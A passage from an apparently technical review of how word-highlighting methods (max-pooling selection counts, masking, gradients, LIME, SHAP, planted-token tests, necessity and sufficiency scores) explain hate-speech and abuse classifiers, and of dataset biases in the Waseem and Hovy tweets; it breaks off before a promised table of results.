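The racist tweets are even less varied. Waseem and Hovy collected 1,972 of them from nine users, and Wiegand and colleagues found that one account had written 99 per cent. "Islam", "muslims" and "muslim" are the three most frequent words in this class. A classifier could do well on these tweets by recognising the topic, or even one person's writing habits. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) asks whether models trained on this collection learn styles of hate or the styles of hateful authors. The usual test scores won't answer this question because, according to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), two users produced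 65 per cent of the hate speech, and their tweets are in both the training set and the test set.

### Relying on a bias, or only fitting one

The highlights are what we might expect to see if DeepHate had picked up the biases in its data, but other explanations would lead us to expect the same highlights. They therefore don't prove that DeepHate picked up those biases, which is a causal claim and implies that the output would change if the suspicious words changed.

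"RT" may score high because retweets in this collection are so often sexist, but it may also score high because it is the first word of the tweet. The untrained encoder of Conneau and colleagues already selected the first and last positions more often than others. Training shifted the selections toward words that carry more meaning, but perhaps not completely. The hidden state at "RT" can also hold information about all the words after it.

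The same doubts apply to two scores that Rizoiu and colleagues call correct. "Destructive" is the last word of the racist tweet, and one of the slurs is the first word of the offensive one. If "RT" had equally high shares in harmless retweets, position would be the better explanation, but the figure doesn't include any harmless retweets.

Rizoiu and colleagues think the classifier flagged the tweet about the caliph because of its Islam-related vocabulary. If so, the word "Muslim" might have been enough to get the racist tweet flagged too, and "destructive" might have made no difference. Replacing "destructive" with "constructive" and running the classifier again would be a quick way to check.

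Rizoiu and colleagues don't list "comedian" among the high-scoring words, though a classifier that had learned the bias in this collection might well rely on it. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the collection's words by how much more often they occur in abusive tweets than chance would predict, and "comedian" came second, after "commentator". The sexist example is also about women comedians. Either DeepHate made little use of the word, or it relied on the word and the selection count didn't show this.

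A random baseline would help here, because many words in hateful tweets seem plausible as highlights. The sexist example has eleven words, and a reader might accept five of them ("not", "sexist", "but", "women" and "comedians") as signs of sexism or of the biased data. Rizoiu and colleagues name three high-scoring words, and two of them are among these five. Three words drawn at random from the tweet would do at least as well about 42 per cent of the time.

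The choice of tweets is another weakness. Rizoiu and colleagues don't say how they picked the six, and none is a harmless tweet that the classifier labelled harmless, so we can't tell whether the highest-scoring words in such a tweet would look any less incriminating. The researchers also don't define in advance what would count as a failure. They treat a high score for "but" as evidence of bias, one for "destructive" as a sign that the method recognised hate, and one for "RT" as merely strange. Six such examples can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, but they can't confirm it.

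Wiegand and colleagues tested a similar suspicion without using highlights. They trained FastText, a simple, fast text classifier, on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, then ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70 per cent of them abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5 per cent were. They also removed 25 topic words, such as "announcer" and "football", from the collection and trained the classifier again. Its F1 score, which combines the share of abusive tweets it finds with the share of its flagged tweets that are abusive, fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered the score to 76.3.

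Samory and colleagues paid people to edit sexist messages as little as possible until they were no longer sexist, for example by changing a claim that women are less smart than men into one that they are less tall. A classifier based on single words, trained on tweets from this collection and a related one, had an F1 of about 90 on ordinary test tweets. Its F1 fell below 70 when the edited messages replaced the non-sexist ones.

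These experiments show that classifiers trained on this data rely on its topics and surface vocabulary. That makes the explanation of DeepHate more believable, but neither group tested DeepHate, and their results don't show that selection counts would identify the words responsible for a classifier's decisions.

### Wang's tests on a related classifier

Wang (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Network Hate Speech Classifiers*, had already gone further by changing the input and observing how the output changed. The classifier also ends in max pooling, with 100 units (coordinates) that feed directly into the final layer. Wang trained it on 24,802 tweets from the collection that later supplied DeepHate's offensive examples. That collection was gathered by searching Twitter for terms listed in Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. About 6 per cent of the tweets are labelled hateful, 77 per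 cent offensive and 17 per cent neither.

Wang replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and plotted how the probability of a label changed. In tweets that the classifier got right, the words with the largest effect were mostly the ones a reader would expect. In many long tweets wrongly labelled offensive, the output depended on a single word or pair of words. In other misclassified tweets, mostly long or hateful ones, masking any one word made little difference. Wang suggests that the network's early layers spread the signal too thinly. Redundant words could have the same effect, as with the second insult in the toy example.

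In one example, the classifier labelled a hateful tweet only offensive. The output was highly sensitive to "those god damn", a phrase that names no group, but not to the anti-Chinese slur beside it. Most people would highlight the slur, but an explanation that did the same would have misrepresented what the classifier responded to. The classifier often made this type of error, labelling 58 per cent of the hateful tweets in the test set offensive and only 31 per cent hateful.

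Masking a word directly tests its effect on the output, which a selection count does not. However, the unknown-word marker has a random embedding, so masking also puts something arbitrary in the word's place. Wang describes the plots inconsistently, as showing the probability of the true label in the main text and of the predicted label in the caption. Those labels differ for the tweet with the slur, and a word could matter a lot for one and little for the other. The plots illustrate four kinds of error with one tweet each, and Wang doesn't report how common each kind is.

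Wang also searched for the tweets that gave each of the 100 pooled units its highest values, to see what the units respond to. This differs from a selection count because it starts with a unit rather than a tweet. Some units were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to "you" followed by a noun phrase. One responded to sports, apparently because "yankee" was a search term, and another to tweets in Dutch, because a sexist search term is also an ordinary Dutch word. Many had no clear meaning.

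Several units responded to the same common sexist slur, though none clearly separated its sexist use from its casual use. A trained abuse classifier therefore seems to have something close to the duplicate coordinates that inflated a word's share of the selection counts in the toy classifier. But Wang shows top tweets for only seven of the units and doesn't report how much weight the final layer gives any of them.

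In the last experiment, Wang added each word in the collection to the end of "they call you" and kept the words that made the classifier answer "hate speech". Removing words that occurred in only one distinct tweet and words with non-alphabetical characters left 101. They included 26 slurs or plurals of slurs from Hatebase, but also "waffle", "squid", "lactose" and dialect words such as "boutta" ("about to"). Wang takes the dialect words as a sign of bias against certain ways of writing.

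The method finds 26 of the 273 Hatebase terms and plurals that Wang checked, or 9.5 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a baseline of words chosen at random. However, three quarters of the words it returns are not in Hatebase. Wang does not report checking whether "squid" or "boutta" also pushes the classifier toward "hate speech" in the tweets where people used them.

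## Experiments on max-pooling classifiers

Several groups have altered a max-pooling classifier's internals or its input text and measured how its output changed. These experiments are better evidence than highlighted examples of whether a selected word matters. But most used film reviews, product reviews or questions sorted by topic, where a single word such as "perfect" or "useless" often determines the label. The results may not carry over to hateful tweets, because abuse can depend on who the target is or whether the writer is quoting someone else.

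### Deliberate and accidental selections

Every coordinate has to select something, so some selections may mean very little. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) calls a selection deliberate if the phrase was selected because it scored high, and accidental if it was selected only because every other phrase scored even lower.

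The classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks, which are simpler than an LSTM. Each filter slides along the text and scores every run of two, three or four words. Max pooling keeps the filter's highest score, a further step sets negative scores to 0, and a linear layer computes the label. Each filter therefore corresponds to one coordinate of the pooled vector, and max pooling selects short phrases instead of single words.

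To tell the two kinds of selection apart, Jacovi and colleagues looked for a threshold for each filter. They assigned each filter to the class for which the final layer gives it the largest weight. They then ran the classifier on many texts and recorded each filter's pooled value and whether the classifier predicted that filter's class. A threshold's purity is the share of texts with pooled values at or above it for which the classifier predicted the filter's class. If 400 texts give a filter a value of at least 1.5, and the classifier predicts the filter's class for 300 of them, a threshold of 1.5 has a purity of 0.75. The researchers set each filter's threshold at the lowest value that reached the purity they wanted.

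They tested the thresholds by replacing every pooled value below its filter's threshold with 0. On short film reviews, a purity of 0.75 discarded about 44 per cent of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on product reviews were similar. One filter lost 99.99 per cent of its values, so the classifier worked almost entirely without it. Counting selections would still have given some phrase credit for that filter in every review.

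This is good evidence that a classifier can do without many of its selections, but the 44 per cent is specific to these networks, which had 10 or 50 filters for each phrase length. Jacovi and colleagues note that with more filters, each one agrees less often with the final decision, so a threshold set for the same purity would discard more selections. Zero is also a natural value for "nothing found" in their networks, where pooled values can't be negative. The values in an LSTM's hidden state lie between −1 and 1, so replacing one with 0 could itself count as evidence. Jacovi and colleagues also measured accuracy, which can stay the same even if the predicted labels of individual texts change.

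An example from Jacovi and colleagues shows how accidental selections affect a count. They trained a network with only ten filters and gave it a favourable review of a product that "fits perfectly". Six of the ten selections came from filters for the negative class. Two filters selected the phrase "very well", with the full stop before it. A count would treat these two selections as equal, although the phrase scored 5.78 in the filter for the positive class and 1.41 in the filter for the negative class. Jacovi and colleagues report that the phrases selected by the negative filters fell below those filters' thresholds.

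Jacovi and colleagues' solution is to show only the selections that pass the threshold, along with the class that each filter supports. This adds the class and, roughly, the size of the winning value, which the count leaves out, but it still omits the size of the weight. A value can pass because it tends to occur alongside other evidence for the class, even if the final layer makes little use of it. They call the resulting explanations more concise and relevant, but they didn't test whether removing the remaining phrases from a review changed its label.

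A word can also matter by preventing a selection. In these networks, a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores. One filter trained on product reviews gave "is surprisingly good" 9.42 but "is not good" only 1.70, because "not" in the middle position subtracts 3.40. If another phrase scores higher than the weakened one, the filter adds nothing to the weakened phrase's count. If the weakened phrase still scores highest, it counts as much as any other selection, even if its score is below the threshold. In either case, the counts would not show that "not" had removed evidence for a positive label.

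An abuse classifier could treat "you are not an idiot" the same way. If "not" keeps the value for an insult low, deleting it might change the label from harmless to abusive, yet the word could have little or no share of the selections.

### Replacing the largest value

In *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, Madasu and Rao questioned whether the largest value is the important one. They changed the pooling step of a convolutional network to keep each filter's second-largest value, then the third-largest, and so on. They tested these changes on five text datasets, three labelled for sentiment, one for question type and one for whether a sentence is subjective. Accuracy rose and fell without a clear pattern, and they concluded that the size of a value has no apparent correlation with its importance.

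The paper doesn't state whether a new network was trained for each rank, which affects what the result shows. If so, each network could learn to put useful information in whichever value it was going to use. Good performance with second-largest values would then show that max pooling isn't the only rule that works, but not that the largest values are unimportant in a network trained to use them, such as DeepHate.

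If Madasu and Rao trained one network with ordinary max pooling and changed the rule afterwards, the result would be more damaging to selection counts, because any rank at which accuracy held up would mean that the network could manage without the values that the count records. But the erratic results make retraining seem more likely. In a fixed network, moving to a lower rank can only reduce the pooled values or leave them unchanged, so we would expect accuracy to decline more steadily. Some of the variation may also be chance, since they report no repeated runs for this experiment.

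Their examples have a different problem, because they chose them from sentences that the network misclassified. Besides "it is also stupider", in which "is" received nearly half of the selections, they show "rainy days and movies about the disintegration of families always get me down", in which "disintegration" received almost none. A network that made too little use of "stupider" could easily get the first sentence wrong, and a small share for the word would then accurately reflect the mistake. The count looks implausible but may still be faithful. Deleting "is" and running the network again would have helped to check whether it is.

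Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, found that the size of a network's responses can be informative. They scored every word in a collection of film reviews by adding up its responses in the first-layer filters. They then trained a new network on the reviews, keeping only the top 5 per cent of words (1,169 of 23,363). Its accuracy was 82.5 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for the network trained on all the words. A network trained on a random 5 per cent of the words was much less accurate.

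Again, the test used a retrained network, so it shows only that the 1,169 words are enough for a new network to learn the task. The original network may have relied on other words as well. Marzban and Crick also gave each word a single score for the whole collection, whereas a selection share applies to a word in a particular text. A word that is informative in general may have no effect on the label of a given tweet.

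### Before and after training

Conneau and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained encoders is a more basic check, because an explanation of what a classifier has learned should look different if the classifier has learned nothing. Their untrained encoder, in which only the word embeddings had been trained, selected words fairly evenly across the sentence, except that it favoured the two ends. Training shifted the selections to the words that carry most of the meaning.

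Training changed which words were selected, and the counts reflect that change, so the uneven counts in the trained encoder are not just a product of the pooling step or the sentence. But the published comparison covers only four sentences, and describing the selected words as "words that carry most of the meaning" is a judgement about plausibility. No one removed the words with high counts to see whether a label changed.

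Another result in the same paper gives a reason to doubt that selection counts show which words a classifier relies on. Conneau and colleagues left the LSTM untrained and trained only a logistic regression on top of it to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The classifier was right 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent with the encoder trained on sentence pairs. To do that well, it presumably has to rely more on words such as "dull" than on words such as "the". But the untrained LSTM determines the selection counts, so training the logistic regression could not change them. If the counts on film reviews are as even as in the four published sentences, they would show little difference between "dull" and "the".

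DeepHate is in a better position because its LSTM and final layer learn together. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) shows how much training the states before pooling can matter when detecting false statements generated by language models. Taking the maximum of the language model's hidden states directly did worse than taking the average in nine of twelve settings, but it did better in all twelve when each token's state first passed through a small network trained for the task.

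This comparison supports the idea that training can make the largest values worth selecting. It also suggests caution about adding max pooling to a language model whose hidden states were never trained for it and then highlighting the words it selects. But the comparison measures the performance of the whole system, which can benefit from max pooling even if the number of coordinates in which a word is selected is a poor guide to that word's effect.

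### Added text and the position of words

The most favourable evidence for selection counts comes from Maini and colleagues, who tested whether pooled networks can find the relevant words in a long text. They compared four bidirectional LSTMs: one with max pooling, one with mean pooling (which averages the hidden states), one with attention, and one that keeps only the final state from each direction. The networks classified film and business reviews by sentiment, and online answers and product reviews by topic.

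In one experiment, the networks were trained normally, then tested on texts with random Wikipedia sentences added. These sentences should have no bearing on whether a film review is favourable. The plain LSTM and the mean-pooled network became much less accurate as more text was added, while the max-pooled network and the one with attention lost much less accuracy.

In another experiment, they added Wikipedia sentences to the training texts as well, so that two thirds of each text was irrelevant. The table gives the percentage accuracy without and with the added sentences, for texts with the original passage in the middle.

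| Task and number of training texts | Plain LSTM | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 10,000 | 86.6 → 50.3 | 87.1 → 84.1 | 87.8 → 86.0 |
| Product reviews, 10,000 | 76.2 → 5.1 | 76.9 → 70.3 | 79.1 → 72.8 |
| Product reviews, 1,000 | 38.5 → 5.3 | 44.8 → 34.4 | 49.6 → 17.0 |
| Short product reviews, 10,000 | 54.0 → 37.9 | 54.4 → 46.5 | 55.9 → 47.0 |

The plain LSTM did no better than guessing on the long texts, both for film reviews (two classes) and product reviews (twenty classes). Max pooling did well with 10,000 training texts, but when trained on only 1,000 product reviews it lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy and fell well below mean pooling. The reviews in the last row are the most relevant to tweets because they average about 29 words. On these, max pooling beat mean pooling by only half a percentage point.

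A max-pooled network can therefore learn to keep irrelevant text from changing its label, but we don't know which words max-pooling selected in this case. The Wikipedia words may have been selected for very few coordinates, or for many coordinates to which the final layer gave little weight. The label would stay the same in either case, but in the second a highlight based on selection counts would colour the Wikipedia sentences. Selection counts would have distinguished the two cases, but Maini and colleagues didn't report them.

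They measured the importance of words by erasure, replacing several consecutive words with a marker for unknown words and recording how much the log probability of the text's label changed. They masked five words at a time in texts of 400 to 500 words, and three at a time in texts of 50 to 60. Then they scaled the changes within each text and averaged them by position across many texts.

For the plain LSTM, words at the two ends of a text had far more effect than words in the middle. The pooled networks had no such bias. When Maini and colleagues trained these networks on passages with Wikipedia sentences added to both ends, importance peaked in the middle, where the original passage was. They point out that someone could get racist or abusive sentences past a plain LSTM by hiding them in the middle of a text, and that pooling would help prevent this, but they didn't test the idea on abusive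 text.

The result partly addresses the concern that "RT" scored high in DeepHate's figure only because it came first. If DeepHate behaves like these networks, its output should not depend especially on the first word. But the selection counts could still be higher at the ends of a tweet, as they were in the untrained encoder. "RT" would then have a high share of the selections without having much effect on the output.

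Mean pooling and attention also removed the position bias. Mean pooling doesn't select words, so a network's ability to respond to words in any position isn't specific evidence for counting selections. The erasure scores measure the size of a change but not its direction, so a word that supports the label and one that opposes it can score the same. Averaging the scores by position also hides which words mattered.

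### A direct test on an abuse classifier

These experiments don't establish whether the words with the largest shares in a given text are the ones whose removal changes the output most. Hosseinia, Dragut and Mukherjee (2020) explicitly present this idea as a hypothesis in *Stance Prediction for Contemporary Issues*. Their classifier decides whether a passage of 100 to 200 words argues for or against a claim, such as that drinking milk is healthy. They count how often max pooling selects each token and call the result an engagement score.

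Hosseinia and colleagues mention earlier work that found important phrases by removing them, but they support their hypothesis only with examples. In a passage in favour of milk, parts of the words "calcium", "niacin" and "riboflavin" had high scores. These words fit the passage, but someone arguing against milk might well discuss calcium too. Apart from the two examples described in detail, all the examples listed are passages that the classifier got right. The classifier's summary joins the max-pooled values to an average of the hidden states and to the last hidden state, so the count covers only a third of it.

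*Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter* (2018) makes the related claim that max pooling pushes words highly indicative of hate speech toward larger values, which it presents as an effect of the design. The 2018 masking experiment described in the previous section measured how individual words affected a hate speech classifier's output, but didn't compare those effects with selection counts. No published study appears to have tested selection shares by erasure on an abuse classifier.

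Such a test would need only a classifier built like DeepHate and perhaps 1,000 tweets by authors who do not appear in its training data. For each tweet, the researchers would remove the highest-ranked word, then the top two, then the top three. After each removal, they would rerun the whole model, including ELMo and the LSTM, and record how far the probability of the original label fell and whether the label changed. Removing the same number of words under each ranking would keep the comparison fair for tweets of different lengths.

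| Words to remove first | Reason for including them |
|---|---|
| Those with the largest selection shares | This is the method under test |
| Words chosen at random | Shares should do better than chance |
| The first and last words | Shares should do better than position alone |
| Those with the largest contributions to the chosen label over its closest rival | This shows what the count loses by omitting the weights and values |
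| Those with the largest effect when removed one at a time | This shows roughly how large an effect is available to find |

If removing the words with the largest shares changed the label no more often than removing random words, there would be no support for using highlights based on shares to explain the label. If shares did better than chance but contributions did clearly better still, there would be little reason to keep using shares. If shares and contributions both beat chance by about the same amount, shares would be good enough. A thousand tweets should be plenty to tell these outcomes apart. If one ranking changed the label in 30 per cent of tweets and another in 20 per cent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points.

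A few more experiments would help explain the result. Discarding a word's hidden state just before pooling, and leaving the others unchanged, would separate the effect of its selections from its influence on neighbouring words. Recounting after each removal would reveal second insults whose values had been second-highest, and it seems to have had a similar effect in the experiment on three-dimensional shapes. The researchers should also try replacing words instead of deleting them, so that the result doesn't depend on tweets with gaps.

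They should report results for abusive and harmless labels separately, because a tweet can be labelled harmless for containing no sign of abuse, and then removing any one word may change nothing. It would also be worth training the classifier from several random starting points, to see whether the same words get the largest shares in versions that label nearly every tweet the same way.

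## Tests of other highlighting methods on abuse classifiers

Most methods of choosing which words to highlight, other than selection counts, work on classifiers without max pooling. Researchers have tested several of these methods on hate and toxicity data, in one case with models whose important words they knew in advance. The results show how a highlight can be wrong even when the method accounts for information that selection counts leave out.

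### Which classifiers have a selection count

Selections can be counted only if the model takes a maximum over tokens or groups of tokens, and many recent abuse classifiers don't. Some build on BERT or a related model such as RoBERTa, whose attention layers let each token's hidden state draw on the whole text. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) describes a RoBERTa classifier that sends only the hidden state at the first position to a linear layer. Every coordinate comes from that position, so there are no selections to count. The classifiers in *Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Based on the MindSpore Framework* (2025) and *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) are more like DeepHate because they include a two-directional LSTM, but they pass its hidden states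 to an attention step.

Large language models are another alternative. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) covers 24 papers on models that assign several hate speech labels at once, and none of the papers used GPT-4 or Llama 3. Other researchers now prompt large language models to answer "Yes" or "No", which doesn't involve a max-pooled summary either.

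*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) still uses max pooling in a convolutional classifier for hate speech in Bangla. The classifier has 100 filters each for groups of two, three and four words. Max pooling reduces their output to 300 numbers, which go straight to the final layer, so the logit divides exactly into contributions. But the contributions belong to overlapping groups of words, and colouring single words would require a rule for sharing the credit. The classifier also sets negative filter values to 0 before pooling. If a filter has no positive value for a message, every group ties at 0, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which group gets the credit.

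The model in *An Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Detecting Online Abusive Language* (Ngo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also pools over groups of words, but it adds an LSTM and a non-linear layer, so the exact split no longer holds. One of the 38 models compared in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies global max pooling after attention, followed by further layers. Selections can therefore still be counted in some current classifiers, but not in those that read out a single position, use attention pooling or answer a prompt.

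### How the other methods score a word

Masking deletes a word or replaces it with a marker, then runs the model again. The word's score is how much the probability of the label falls. A positive score means the word supported the label, and a negative score means it counted against the label. Masking tests each word with all the others still present, so it can miss redundant insults, as in the toy example.

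Gradient methods calculate how fast the classifier's output changes with each number in a word's embedding. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, so the method also needs a rule for combining these slopes into one score for each word. The L2 rule takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never negative. Another rule takes their average, so positive and negative slopes can cancel.

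Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products:

score of word t = (slope 1 × value 1) + (slope 2 × value 2) + …

The result estimates how far the logit would fall if the word's embedding became all zeros, assuming the slopes stayed the same. The contribution formula for max pooling applies this calculation to the hidden states instead of the embeddings. The slope for h_tj is W_cj if token t had the largest value in coordinate j, and 0 otherwise.

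Slopes can mislead when the classifier is already confident. At a logit of 6, the probability is 0.998, and a small change in the logit moves it only about a hundredth as much as at a logit of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, addresses this by moving in small steps from a baseline, such as embeddings that are all zeros, to the real text. It averages the slopes along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the word's embedding and the baseline. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the text and the baseline.

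LIME makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the text with random words masked and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the words present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. A word's score is its coefficient in that formula. SHAP also runs the model on partial texts, but it uses the outputs to estimate each word's Shapley value, which divides the credit between two insults if each is enough for the label.

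Attention weights come from the model itself. The abuse classifier in *Pay "Attention" to Your Context when Classifying Abusive Language* (Chakrabarty, Gupta and Muresan, 2019) compares each token's transformed hidden state with a learned vector and converts the similarities into weights that sum to 1. It then summarizes the text as the weighted sum of the hidden states. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that attention gives insight into which words contribute to the decision. Like selection shares, these weights sum to 1, have no sign and are computed before the final layer runs.

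A more drastic approach is to build a classifier from two networks. The first chooses some of the words, and the second assigns the label from those words alone. The words left out can't affect the second network directly, but the first network reads the whole text and can pass on information through its choice. For instance, it might learn to choose "the" whenever it detects abuse and "a" whenever it doesn't. The second network would get the label right, but a reader couldn't tell from the chosen word why the text got that label.

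| Method | Sign? | Depends on the class? | Cost for one text | Tests a change in the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection share | No | No | Almost nothing | No |
| Masking | Yes | Yes | One run per word | Yes |
| Gradient, L2 | No | Partly | One gradient calculation | No |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Yes | One gradient calculation | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | One gradient calculation per step | Only blends of the text and a baseline |
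| LIME | Yes | Yes | Hundreds or thousands of runs | Yes, many words at once |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes | Many runs | Yes, many words at once |
| Attention weights | No | No | Almost nothing | No |
| Choosing words first | No | Possibly | Training a special model | Yes, since the second network sees only the chosen words |

The L2 gradient depends only partly on the class because it gives the same score for both classes when a two-class classifier has a single logit.

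Highlighting methods can differ greatly in the time and memory they need. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) timed several methods on BERT and on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Masking took 0.33 seconds per text on BERT and 4.2 seconds on Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.03 and 0.24 seconds for a gradient. Integrated gradients took 1.8 seconds on Qwen3-4B but needed about 102 gigabytes of memory, five times as much as a plain gradient. Outsiders see only the output of commercial moderation tools, so explaining a tool's decisions requires many queries. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) applied SHAP only to the texts from two datasets that the tools had misclassified, and still needed more than a million queries.

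### Planting the words that matter

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, devised a way to know in advance which words a classifier relies on. They copied examples from a dataset, inserted special tokens and set each label by a rule based only on those tokens. Under the simplest rule, a single token decides the label. Under the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. Under the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. Bastings and colleagues added these examples to the original data, making it 20 per cent larger, and trained classifiers on the mixture.

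They also checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained planted tokens, the models were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the models' labels, so a faithful highlight should rank them first.

One dataset consists of Wikipedia comments, about 9 per cent of which are toxic. The table shows the fraction of planted tokens that each method ranked first (for the first rule) or in the top two (for the other rules).

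| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

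The L2 gradient was nearly perfect on BERT and the worst of the four on the LSTM. Integrated gradients did the reverse, but its score for a single token on BERT rose from 0.41 to 0.69 when the baseline was the embedding of BERT's mask marker instead of zeros. Good results for a method on one abuse classifier are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

The second rule, which makes the label depend on two tokens, is the closest to real abuse, because a word may be abusive only in combination with a target. LIME found the token every time on both models when the label depended on one, but on BERT it found only 59 per cent of the tokens when the label depended on two.

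Bastings and colleagues trained and tested each model only once, and real classifiers rarely rely on one or two invented tokens. Their test is still harder to dispute than a figure that highlights plausible words, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the words. It would also suit selection counts, since a planted token could decide the label and still have a small share of the selections, like "clown" in the toy classifier. Bastings and colleagues released their modified datasets, so trying this would take little work.

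### Examples from misogyny detection

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) looked at errors that abuse classifiers make. They trained BERT models on 4,000 English and 5,000 Italian tweets and compared gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and SOC (sampling and occlusion), which masks a word repeatedly while varying the words around it.

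The English classifier labelled "You are a smart woman" and "Ann is in the kitchen" misogynous. It gave the same label to an insult aimed at a boy, in which the model had split a slur into two tokens. The second column below gives the change in the probability of "misogynous" when one token is erased. The other columns give scores, scaled so that their absolute values in each text add up to 1.

| Token | Change when erased | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP | SOC |
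|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" | −0.48 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| "Ann" | −0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| "kitchen" | −0.24 | 0.21 | −0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| First part of the slur | −0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Second part of the slur | −0.36 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

Integrated gradients gave "woman", "Ann" and "kitchen" the wrong sign. Attention did not help either, because its pattern varied between layers of the network and between parts of the same layer. Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and SOC as faithful and plausible, and reject gradients and attention.

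The reported numbers support this less clearly than the paper suggests. SHAP gave the first part of the slur its highest score, although erasing it changed the probability by only 0.002. SOC gave "kitchen" a lower score than "the". In all three texts, the plain gradient gave its highest score to the token whose removal lowered the probability most, which is consistent with its good results on BERT in the planted-token test. But its scores are unsigned and close together. "Smart" got 0.25, nearly as much as "woman", though erasing "smart" barely changed the probability.

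An Italian example shows why the sign of a word's score matters. A vulgar two-word interjection kept the classifier from recognising a misogynous sentence. Erasing the first word raised the probability of "misogynous" by 0.95, and erasing the second raised it by 0.80. SHAP and SOC both gave the first word a strongly negative score, but SHAP gave the second only −0.01. A highlight based on selection shares could have coloured both words strongly without showing the sign, and readers would have taken them as evidence for abuse or as the reason for a harmless label, depending on what they expected.

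Attanasio and colleagues judged plausibility themselves on a handful of texts they chose, so we can't compare the methods' average accuracy. For one slur, however, they checked the suspicion against more data. The false-positive rate was 0.93 among test tweets containing the slur and 0.49 across the whole test set.

### The objection to erasing words

All these comparisons use the effect of erasing a word as the standard. The main objection is that the output may change because the shortened text is strange, not because the word is gone. For example, erasing "is" from "Ann is in the kitchen" raised the probability of "misogynous" by 0.15. Perhaps "is" was evidence against misogyny, or perhaps the odd wording of "Ann in the kitchen" affected the output. We can't tell which from the increase alone.

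A special mask marker doesn't fully solve the problem. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that BERT's general training includes the mask marker, but its later training to detect hate speech does not. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME usually identified more planted tokens on BERT when it used the marker for unknown words instead of the mask marker. They suggest the same reason, as their models' later training had included the unknown-word marker. Deleting words did worse, on average, than either kind of masking.

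One response is to fill the gap with a likely word and average over several fillings. But Balkır and colleagues cite earlier work finding that BERT predicts the masked word correctly about half the time. If the model keeps restoring the same insult, the insult will seem unimportant. They therefore use a language model that fills each gap with one to seven tokens, and train it only on harmless texts. Otherwise, the model might generate hateful text around an identity term, and the effect of that text would be wrongly attributed to the term.

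This makes the altered texts more natural, but Balkır and colleagues found their quality mixed, and lower when there were more gaps to fill. It also changes the test slightly, because each word is replaced with a harmless alternative instead of being removed, which is often a better test for an abuse classifier.

Another reply is to erase random words as a comparison. If strangeness alone changed the output, erasing random words should change it about as much as erasing the highlighted ones. This only partly solves the problem, because losing a noun can damage a sentence more than losing "the". Planted tokens avoid the problem by providing a right answer without erasing anything. Researchers can also train a new model on altered texts, but it may rely on different words from the original model, as with the retrained networks of Marzban and Crick.

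I think erasure tests still have some use, because they are much more direct than judging colours by eye. If deleting, masking and replacing words all produce a large effect, the strangeness of the altered text is unlikely to be the only cause. Small differences between methods deserve less trust.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A word can be important because the label would change without it, which Balkır and colleagues call necessity, or because it would produce the label almost regardless of the rest of the text, which they call sufficiency. In their example, "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity for a good hate speech classifier, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful.

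To estimate a word's necessity, they mask random sets of words that include it, let the language model fill the gaps, and count how often the label changes. To estimate its sufficiency, they keep the word, replace random sets of other words, and count how often the label stays the same. The necessity estimate gives more weight to texts with few changes, and the sufficiency estimate gives more weight to texts that keep few of the original words. They make enough altered texts to change each word about 100 times.

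Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers, two on each of three collections, one with hate labels and the other with broader abuse labels. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a set of short texts built from templates to expose particular weaknesses. They measured the scores of "women" and "Muslims" in explicitly hateful sentences that the classifiers got right. They then checked how often the classifiers flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups, such as "I live with two Muslims". The results for "Muslims" were as follows.

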